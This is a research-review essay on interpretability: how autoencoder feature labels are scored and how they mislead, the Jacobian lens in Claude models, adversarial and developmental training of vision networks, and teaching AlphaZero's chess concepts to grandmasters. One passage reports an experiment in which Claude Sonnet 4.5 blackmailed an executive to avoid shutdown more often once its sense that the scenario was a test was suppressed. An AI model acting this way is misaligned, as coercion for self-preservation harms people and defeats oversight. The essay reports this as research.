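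Each feature contributes to x̂ along its own direction. Suppose the list has just two numbers and the autoencoder has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild the activity (1.2, 1.6) from 1.2 of the first direction and 1.6 of the second, for a total of 2.8, or from 2 of the third direction alone, for a total of 2. The penalty favours the third direction because its total is smaller. That direction might correspond to dates, but nothing in the training checks whether the features match human categories or whether the language model uses them.

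Dohyun Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, examined an autoencoder that splits the 3,584 numbers in one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features. (Kim did not work on TCAV or HIVE.) The paper describes a known fault called absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where another feature is active instead. Two features can also divide a concept between them with no clear boundary. Each feature looks coherent, so checking them one at a time does not reveal these faults.

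### Writing a label and scoring it

Nobody can read the texts for 16,384 features. The usual procedure therefore gives a language model, the explainer, some snippets that strongly activate a feature, with the active tokens marked, and asks for a short label. Another model, the scorer, sees only the label and some new snippets. There are three common ways to score its predictions:

- In *simulation*, it predicts the feature's activity on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real activity.
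- In *detection*, it predicts which snippets activate the feature.
- In *fuzzing*, it sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

Researchers have recently chosen the texts for writing and testing labels more carefully. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the researchers sorted texts into bands by how strongly they activated a feature. They wrote each label from 10 texts across the bands, and the scorer then had to put 50 texts into the right bands. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the models Qwen and Mistral scored each other's labels on articles that neither had used to write them. The test also included harder examples, in which the feature was inactive but a similar feature was active.

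### A feature labelled "dates"

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 texts in a collection contain dates. A feature fires (has a value above zero) on 50 texts, 20 of which contain dates. The label "dates" is therefore right for 20 / 50 = 40% of the texts on which the feature fires, and the feature fires on 20 / 200 = 10% of the texts with dates. The ten texts on which it fires most strongly may still all contain dates, and an explainer given only those would reasonably label the feature "dates".

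A scorer that applies this label perfectly predicts that the feature fires on exactly the texts that contain dates. For yes-or-no predictions like these, the AUC is the average of the share of firing texts that the scorer identifies and the share of silent texts that it rejects. Of the 9,950 silent texts, 180 contain dates, so the scorer rejects 98.2% of them.

| Firing texts in the test | Silent texts in the test | AUC |
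|---|---|---|
| The ten strongest | Random | (100% + 98.2%) / 2 = 0.99 |
| All 50 | Random | (40% + 98.2%) / 2 = 0.69 |
| All 50 | Only texts with dates | (40% + 0%) / 2 = 0.20 |

Including the weaker firings shows that many of them are unrelated to dates. But the test with random silent texts still finds few of the dates that the feature misses, because 50 such texts would contain only 0.9 dates on average. In a sample of 50 firing and 50 random silent texts, the feature would seem to catch about 96% of the dates. The last row shows why harder examples matter. If the missed dates activate a similar feature, as happens with absorption, choosing texts on which that feature fires is a good way to find them.

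The explainer may also have missed a better label. All 50 texts might be official notices, only some of which give a date. Kim and colleagues call this "missed context" and distinguish it from "noisy activation", in which the texts have nothing in common and the autoencoder is at fault. Their system, DECODE, collects labels from three language models and treats agreement between them as a sign of reliability, alongside the scores and a person's reading of the texts. But three models shown the same ten strongest texts would all produce the label "dates", so agreement helps only if the models are also shown weaker examples.

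Automatic scoring can be defended by showing that scorers apply labels much as people do, but this does not validate the labels. In *C2R* (2026), a scorer based on GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. This supports the scorer, although the lower correlation may mean that many of the matches were easy cases. In the "dates" example, the scorer makes no mistakes about dates, but its AUC of 0.99 is still misleading.

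### Different texts, different labels

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated a chosen unit in BERT, an early language model. The sentences from one dataset seemed to share a clear pattern, but the same unit could appear to mean something else on another dataset. For example, a hypothetical unit that responds to four-digit numbers would seem to detect years if researchers searched history books, and prices if they searched car catalogues.

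Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. They recommend using several datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues' comparison of probe datasets would suggest the same for images.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far label scores depend on such choices. For each experiment, they took about 250 autoencoder features from one of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They then scored the features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their measure of reliability is

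ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score changes from one run to the next. An ICC near 1 means features keep their scores, while an ICC near 0 means a feature's score in one run barely predicts its score in the next. The researchers call values below 0.5 poor.

| What changed between runs (Pythia / Apertus) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
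|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random sample from one collection | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a label barely changed its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that these scores depend on the label's meaning. But drawing a new random sample from the same texts changed how the features ranked. Under simulation and detection, the ten features with the highest-scoring labels in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

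The averages did not show any of this. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of texts, so the method would look stable to a researcher who reported only the average. But the high score that leads someone to pick out the "dates" feature may be due to luck.

Changing the text collection is a less clear test than redrawing the sample, because a feature may be specific to one kind of text, such as computer code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this but point out that scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. They tested whether scores are repeatable, not whether the scores measure the right thing. An ICC can also be low because the labels differ little in quality.

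*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) reports that features in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest activations, may look interpretable on their strongest examples but switch off when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. This happens mostly to rare features and near the cutoff. If k is 32 and a "dates" feature ranks 32nd with a value of 1.00, just ahead of another feature at 0.99, a tiny change in wording can reverse their order and set "dates" to zero. The feature could therefore miss many dates even if its direction in the model represents dates well.

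### Good labels for an untrained network

Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check for attribution maps has a counterpart for labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned little or nothing about language. They compared several random versions of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the ordinary trained versions. Some random versions had entirely random weights, while another kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the model.

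As a control, a trained model received new random numbers every time a token appeared, so a token such as "papers" had no consistent representation for an autoencoder to find. For each autoencoder, a version of Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features and then predicted their activity.

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was close to chance. High average scores therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found something the language model learned.

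A random network's activations can still encode which token it received. Suppose the input is x = D · z, where z lists a few active signals and D gives each a direction. Multiplying x by any matrix W, including a random one, gives W · x = (W · D) · z, which contains the same signals in new directions. An autoencoder can then recover them. This is a simplified model, since real networks also contain nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much of their result it explains.

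Their examples also show that an explainer can write an elaborate label for a feature that responds to a single token. In one untrained network, a feature was active on the token "papers" in texts about abrasive papers, essays and vehicle documents. The label described written documents, such as academic papers and court documents, which doesn't fit the abrasive papers. In another random network, a feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labelled it as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it, but the accurate description is simply "the token Stark".

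The same paper also contains evidence in favor of autoencoders. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and three bits for one whose activity is spread evenly over eight. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and good labels. In random networks, features with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. The trained networks therefore seem to contain more abstract features than the random ones, a difference that the average score does not show.

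Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also found clear differences between trained and random networks. In one, label scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. In the other, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure about chess games from trained networks than from random ones. The gap in label scores was also wider in the smaller Pythia models. Heap and colleagues claim that these scores cannot establish that autoencoders find something of value in trained models, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing.

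### From firing to output

Even a label that predicted every firing wouldn't show whether the feature affects the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests both the label's predictions and the unit's effect on the output. A unit passes the observational test if it is active on all the texts that refer to the concept in its label, and on no others. To pass, the "dates" feature would need to score 100% on both of the measures where it scored 40% and 10%.

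Their intervention test checks whether the concept affects the output *through* the unit. For a "dates" unit, one could give the model a text about 1648, set the unit to the value it has for 1918, and see whether an answer that depends on the year changes accordingly. If the answer didn't change, the unit might be irrelevant to it. If the only change was an extra bracket, the unit would affect the output, but not in the way the label suggests.

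Huang and colleagues applied the two tests to labels that GPT-4 wrote for single units in an older language model, GPT-2 XL. They report that even the most confident labels had high error rates and that the units had little or none of the causal effect the labels implied.

This is strong evidence against those labels, but it doesn't show whether labels for autoencoder features have the same problem. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers developed autoencoders largely to avoid that. Huang and colleagues themselves question whether single units are the right thing to label. A concept may also be spread over many units, so that changing one has little effect.

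There is some evidence that autoencoder features can affect a model's outputs. Van der Ben and colleagues cite early work in which researchers steered a model by changing its features. Steering shows what a feature can do when set to a chosen value, which may be far above its usual level. Testing whether the model relies on the feature in ordinary text would require removing it or varying it within its normal range.

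They also note that autoencoders do not consistently beat simpler methods on practical tasks, and that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting points learn different features. For finding dates, the obvious simpler method is a linear probe of the kind TCAV uses. It would probably beat a feature that catches 10% of dates because, unlike the autoencoder, it is trained specifically to find them.

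Autoencoders are useful for exploration because, unlike probes, they need no labelled examples and may find something no one thought to look for. This is the usual defence when a probe does better than an autoencoder feature. But if a researcher already has a category in mind, the comparison is fair, and a feature that does worse than the probe needs some other advantage, such as a demonstrated effect on the model's output.

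### Words that a model is disposed to say

A different approach is to name a direction after its effect on the output, instead of the texts that activate it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each layer, they computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the activity at one token in that layer, and h_final is the activity in the last layer at the same token or a later one. They averaged this gradient over 1,000 prompts, so that it reflects the general tendency of a direction and not its role in one text. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens, gives a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens.

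Each word in the vocabulary gets its own direction, so no second model has to write a label. The direction for "spider" is by definition one that tends to make the model output "spider", now or later. Showing that adding this direction makes the model mention spiders would therefore prove little. The informative tests are those where the model outputs something other than the labelled word.

#### Spiders and ants

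The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the word lists for its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the activity lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant". When they swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else, the model answered 6.

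Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, this kind of swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This makes it less likely that the "spider" direction simply contains some of the answer "8", and is good evidence that the direction affects the output as we would expect from its label.

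Other swaps were less reliable. Exchanging "France" for "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when asked about France, but in a wider test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps failed most often when the original word was only weakly present in the model's activity.

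#### The right label but no effect

The most useful experiment for separating the three claims used eight short passages, each in a recognisable language that the text never named. For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the word lists for every task. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
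| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The label describes the passage correctly in all four tasks, but the direction affects the answer as the label suggests only in the first two. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the list and concluded that the model continued in Spanish because of that direction would be giving a meaningful and plausible but false explanation. The model evidently has some other way to keep writing in Spanish.

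A model can also use information that never appears in the lists. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines of text at about the right width although no number words appeared in the lists, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the lines were, number words did appear, and the same swap changed its answer. The model used the same information in both cases, but represented it in a form with a readable name only when the question required one.

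Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the nameable directions account for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activity, but that figure does not measure the directions' importance. For 90 questions with an unstated middle step, they built a representation of that step without using the lens, then split it into a nameable part and a remainder. The nameable part explained 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the nameable part fixed.

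How much the model relies on word directions differs greatly between tasks. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions that required an intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model could still judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before.

#### Reading motives from words

Readers can be tempted to infer more than a category from the lens's word lists. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and the lists included words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed 28 directions of this kind, the share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

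The fall is close to what we would expect from the lens's definition, since the removed directions promote words like "fake". The blackmail is more informative because none of the removed words is about blackmail. It suggests that the model held back partly because it treated the scenario as a test, though it still refrained in 93% of cases. Removing 28 directions may also disturb a model in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues controlled for this in several other experiments by applying random disturbances of matched size, and the blackmail result needs the same control.

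The paper's interpretation of the word "damn" is more speculative. When the model was told not to think about something while copying a sentence, the word appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. The word looks like a reaction to failing at the task, but the paper notes that this has not been shown, because the instruction itself could have produced the word.

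Unlike the scores for autoencoder labels, these experiments mostly test effects, not whether a word appears on all the right texts and no others. After only the word "shark", the list included "submarine". Gurnee and colleagues also found lists they could not make sense of, and the lens has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. Even a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify how the three are related, so a reader who takes it to mean "a spider has eight legs" is supplying the relation.

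## Changing the model or teaching people its features

If a model relies on patterns that people cannot recognise, a faithful explanation of it has to mention those patterns. Engineers can avoid this problem by training the model to rely on features that people perceive, or people can try to learn the features the model already uses. Ilyas and colleagues recommend changing the model. They think a model will be both robust and interpretable only if its training explicitly includes "human priors", which are assumptions about which features should count.

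### Training against an adversary

The usual way to do this is adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training lowers the average of the *worst* loss that an adversary could cause:

E[ max L(x + δ, y) ]

Here L is the loss, y is the true label, and the maximum is over all changes δ that the adversary may make to the picture x. Each step of training has two parts:

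1. For each picture, search for the small change that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the network so that it gives the true label for the changed pictures.

After the first part, a useful, non-robust feature points to the wrong class, so a network that relies on it does badly, and training pushes the network towards features that still point to the right class. However, the method includes no description of human vision, and its limit on the size of the change only roughly approximates what people would fail to notice.

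#### Two Gaussian classes

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect exactly for a simple case. Two classes are equally common, and the pictures in each form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. One cloud is centred on μ and the other on −μ, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the pictures vary in each direction. A classifier that fits this model to the data computes

C(x) = sign( xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ )

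so its weights are Σ⁻¹μ, and its gradient points the same way. Because the formula divides by the variance, the classifier gives large weights to directions in which the pictures hardly vary.

They prove that the classifier in this case is vulnerable because two measures of distance don't match. The adversary's limit applies to the ordinary distance between pictures, while the classifier measures distance relative to how much the pictures vary. They also prove that, for a given total variance, an attack does the least damage when the variance is the same in every direction.

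Adversarial training leaves the estimated mean unchanged but replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows from zero as the adversary becomes stronger. The classifier then acts as if the pictures varied more than they do, which matters most in the directions where they vary least.

As a result, the gradient aligns better with the line between the two class averages. This third theorem compares worst cases over all possible means. It helps explain why the gradients of robust networks tend to look more meaningful, since that line is the average difference between, say, a cat picture and a dog picture.

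#### A case with two features

Suppose the two classes have means (1, 0.2) and (−1, −0.2), and the features have variances 1 and 0.01. The first feature is easy to see because its class averages are 2 apart, but it varies so much that it would give the right label only 84% of the time on its own. The second feature's averages are only 0.4 apart, which we can assume people don't notice, but it varies so little that it would give the right label 98% of the time.

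The standard weights are (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20). Their cosine with the class mean is only about 0.25, because the gradient points almost entirely along the hidden feature. A simplified version of the theorem's formula adds 0.25 to each variance. The weights become (1/1.25, 0.2/0.26), or about (0.80, 0.77), and the cosine rises to about 0.84. The full formula with 1/λ = 0.25 gives weights of about (0.69, 0.66) and nearly the same cosine.

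| | Standard classifier | With 0.25 added to each variance |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 20) | (0.80, 0.77) |
| Hidden feature's share of the difference between the average class scores | 80% | 16% |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 98.7% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy if an adversary can move each picture by a distance of 0.25 | 50% | 80% |

An explanation that named only the visible feature would be badly wrong about the first classifier and mostly right about the second, but the second is more than ten points less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues note that this loss of accuracy is not inevitable. They describe similar data on which a classifier could be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training finds one that is accurate but not robust.

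The second classifier's weights are almost equal, so a map of its gradients would mark both features about equally, even though the visible feature contributes five times as much to the difference between the classes. A gradient can therefore align well with what people see and still be a poor measure of how much each feature matters.

Real networks are more complex than two-feature Gaussian models. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, reports that the internal representations of robust networks seem closer to human intuition, but adds the condition "if this property were to be confirmed". Caution is warranted because the robust network that Carter and colleagues tested also made confident predictions from pixel subsets that look meaningless to people.

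### Removing cues that people cannot see

In *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021) started from a known weakness of human vision instead of a limit on size. People hardly notice differences in very fine detail, which is why JPEG compression can discard some of it, but networks detect them easily. The researchers therefore steer the network away from such features during training. This works only if the classes also differ in some way that people can see.

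They first tested the idea on a task with planted cues. They took 10,000 photographs of faces, darkened rows of pixels in a fine, regular pattern, and put a small white square at a random place in each. They left another 10,000 photographs unchanged. A network learned to separate the two groups perfectly, but its attention maps, which show how it weights different parts of a picture, showed little weight on the square.

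The researchers then passed all the pictures through a bilateral filter, which smooths fine texture but keeps edges, and trained a new network, which reached 99.8% accuracy. The overlap between its maps and the square rose from 0.00 to 0.27, while the overlap with the darkened area fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Erasing the square and checking whether the new network failed would have given more direct evidence than the maps.

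#### Real and generated faces

The main experiment used photographs of real people and faces generated by a program called StyleGAN. The generated faces differ from real photographs in their finest detail.

| Network | Pictures it was tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original pictures | Original | 99.97% |
| Trained on filtered pictures | Filtered | 98.57% |
| Trained on original pictures | Filtered | 50.00% |

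The last row reports the kind of test that most of the masking experiments lacked, one that removes the hidden cue but leaves much of the visible content in place. The original network then did no better than guessing, so it could not do the task from what remained. Part of the drop may have occurred because the filtered pictures were unlike those it was trained on. Wang and colleagues also did not measure how well people tell the filtered faces apart, so the new network's 98.57% may partly depend on cues that survived the filter but people still cannot see.

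Eighty-four people compared attention maps from the two networks. Each person saw 20 generated faces and, for each one, chose the map closer to their own idea of why the face was fake. The maps from the network trained on filtered pictures got 71% of the votes, and 69 of the 84 participants preferred them overall. These maps often highlighted mismatched earrings, odd teeth or strange eyes. The votes measure plausibility, since the participants knew nothing about what either network used.

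A deletion test is more relevant to faithfulness. When the researchers deleted the 20% of pixels that the new network's maps ranked highest, its accuracy fell almost to chance, and random deletion lowered it much less. The original network was still about 99% accurate after they deleted the 20% of pixels its maps ranked highest, but deleting a random 20% reduced its accuracy to chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to the network's use of fine detail, which is spread over the whole picture. Scattered holes disturb that detail everywhere, while a few connected holes leave most of it intact. They conclude that this kind of deletion test does not apply to the original network's maps. One could equally conclude that the maps failed the test because a heatmap can only show locations, and this network did not rely on a particular location. The sentence "it uses fine texture across the whole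 picture" would have been more faithful than any heatmap, although people could not use that description to sort faces.

### Training on poor images

Training can also imitate how people learn to see, rather than filter out one known cue. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to degrade a network's training pictures. At first the pictures are blurred, almost colourless, and show only the strongest contrasts. They gradually improve during training, with each pass through the data counting as two months of age in one version.

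The researchers tested what the networks had learned using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. *Shape bias*, the share of decisions that follow the shape, is about 0.96 for adults and usually between 0.2 and 0.4 for networks. These pictures make a good test because a network that uses shape would label each one differently from a network that uses texture.

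On a collection of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 62.99%. Lu and colleagues trained three versions with different settings. The one tuned for accuracy reached a shape bias of 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network, at 65.03%. A balanced version reached 0.83 and lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The version tuned for shape reached 0.90, about the level of a four-year-old.

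In a version of the experiment that varied one aspect of eyesight at a time, immature contrast vision alone raised shape bias to 0.73, while blur alone, which earlier work had emphasised, raised it only to 0.41. The order of the degradations also mattered, as networks that received the same ones in random order made fewer decisions by shape.

The balanced version was also more accurate on damaged pictures, and its accuracy roughly tracked people's as blur increased. It was right 39% of the time against one standard adversarial attack at the highest strength tested, compared with 11% for the ordinary network. Adversarially trained networks did well against attacks related to those in their training, but were less accurate than the developmental networks on many kinds of ordinary damage.

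In a second test, Lu and colleagues used scenes whose elements are arranged to form a hidden outline, which people recognise easily. A network trained by an earlier method on pictures with altered textures had a high shape bias, but identified only 14.32% of the outlines. The developmental version tuned for shape identified 36.21%, more than any other model in the comparison. The researchers warn that a high score on the first test does not necessarily mean that a network processes shape. Their own network still missed almost two thirds of the outlines, so "it recognises things by their shape" describes it only loosely.

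Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, compared the points at which people and networks could identify objects in pictures that emerged gradually from extreme blur or noise. They used 800 pictures and tested 20 people in each condition. The networks had been trained on clear, blurred, noisy or weather-damaged pictures. All the networks trained on damaged pictures matched the human thresholds better than those trained on clear ones. The noise-trained networks matched them best, while training with blur improved robustness most broadly. Snow, fog and rain helped less, apparently because they damage the pictures less severely.

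These thresholds show which pictures are hard for both people and networks, but not whether both rely on the same features. Similarly, in the study by Re Depaolini and Hasson, good predictions of people's authenticity ratings did not show that people and networks rely on the same features.

### Objections to changing the model

The explanation now describes a different model, so if a company keeps using the original face classifier, maps from the filtered one reveal nothing about it. The two networks are hard to tell apart from their answers because, at the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report, both must be right on the same test faces at least 98.5% of the time. Yet one depends on fine detail that the filter removes before the other receives the picture. The problem disappears if the new model replaces the old one, which is what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind when they tied explanation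 to training.

Replacing the network may reduce accuracy. A fall from 99.97% to 98.57% would mean 43 mistakes instead of one in a test set of 3,000 faces, the size implied by the researchers' division of the data. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do with the explanations. If a reviewer can use them to catch all 43 mistakes, the less accurate network gives better decisions overall, but none of these studies tested this. The accuracy-tuned network of Lu and colleagues shows that a model can be brought closer to human perception without losing accuracy, at least for photographs of ordinary objects.

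It is harder to show that the new model really uses the features its explanations name. If every picture passes through an input filter before reaching the network, whatever the filter deletes completely cannot affect the output, but this doesn't show which of the remaining features the network uses. Adversarial and developmental training guarantee even less, because the finished network receives full pictures with all their hidden detail. The balanced network of Lu and colleagues was still wrong on 61% of pictures under the attack described above, so tiny changes continued to affect it.

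Researchers could test directly whether a network has switched from a known hidden cue to visible ones. They could combine the coarse content of a real face with the fine detail of a generated one, and vice versa, then see which part decides the label. A network that had switched would follow the coarse content. The test depends on knowing where the hidden cue is, so it would not work for someone who changes a model to remove *unknown* hidden features.

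### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The other approach is to teach people the model's features and leave the model unchanged. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, although it never saw a human game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not already have and tried to teach those concepts to people.

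#### Finding something worth teaching

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it had considered. For each position they looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity along a worse one. Among the directions that satisfy this, they took one with few non-zero entries. Such a direction might stand for something the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that *avoid* something, they reversed the inequality.

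The researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts they found would be ones AlphaZero learned late. They then filtered the candidate concepts in two ways.

- *Teachability.* They found positions that illustrate the concept and took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move on fewer than 20% of them. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
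- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each direction from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games, and again from its activity on games between human grandmasters. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both stages. The novelty test compares games rather than what players know, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely appears in human play. Schut and colleagues also accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones.

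#### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

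| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen for a long-term advantage. Without that weakness, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward.

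Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But their published counts show eight gains, two losses and a total improvement of 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, which implies a standard error of at least about 0.32. With an error of 0.32, the average would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, if the concepts count as independent.

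The lack of a comparison group matters more. The researchers had compared their artificial student with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players may have learned to expect surprising moves and looked for them in the later puzzles. The researchers raise this possibility but think it less likely for players who routinely search for unobvious ideas. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, because there were so few to split at random. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

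#### What this validates

If the gains are real, people can learn to apply something that researchers extracted from a network without first naming it. The set of human-meaningful explanations can therefore grow, since training may let people use a category that nobody can apply today. The people in this case, however, were among the best players in the world.

The scores do not show that the players learned the same concept as the network. Half of the good predictors in the study by Baer and colleagues could not state the correct rule, and a grandmaster could similarly find AlphaZero's move for a different reason. The scores also do not show that AlphaZero's choice of move depends on the direction v. Testing this would require changing the network's activity along v and checking whether its choice changes.

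Chess is also an unusually favourable case for teaching, because every piece is in plain view and the players only needed to learn what to look for. The high collarbone that can hint at a patient's race in some X-rays is likewise visible to people who know to look for it. Teaching seems promising for such features. It cannot make people see detail too fine for their eyes, but an instrument that enlarges or recolours the detail might.

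Schut and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to other systems but tried it only on AlphaZero. They chose chess partly because the quality of a new idea is easier to check there than in science or medicine. An attempt outside games might resemble Wang and colleagues' study of generated faces, in which 73.2% of participants felt they had become better at recognising fake faces after comparing the heatmaps. Wang and colleagues did not test whether they had, which would have required showing participants new faces without heatmaps before and after the training.
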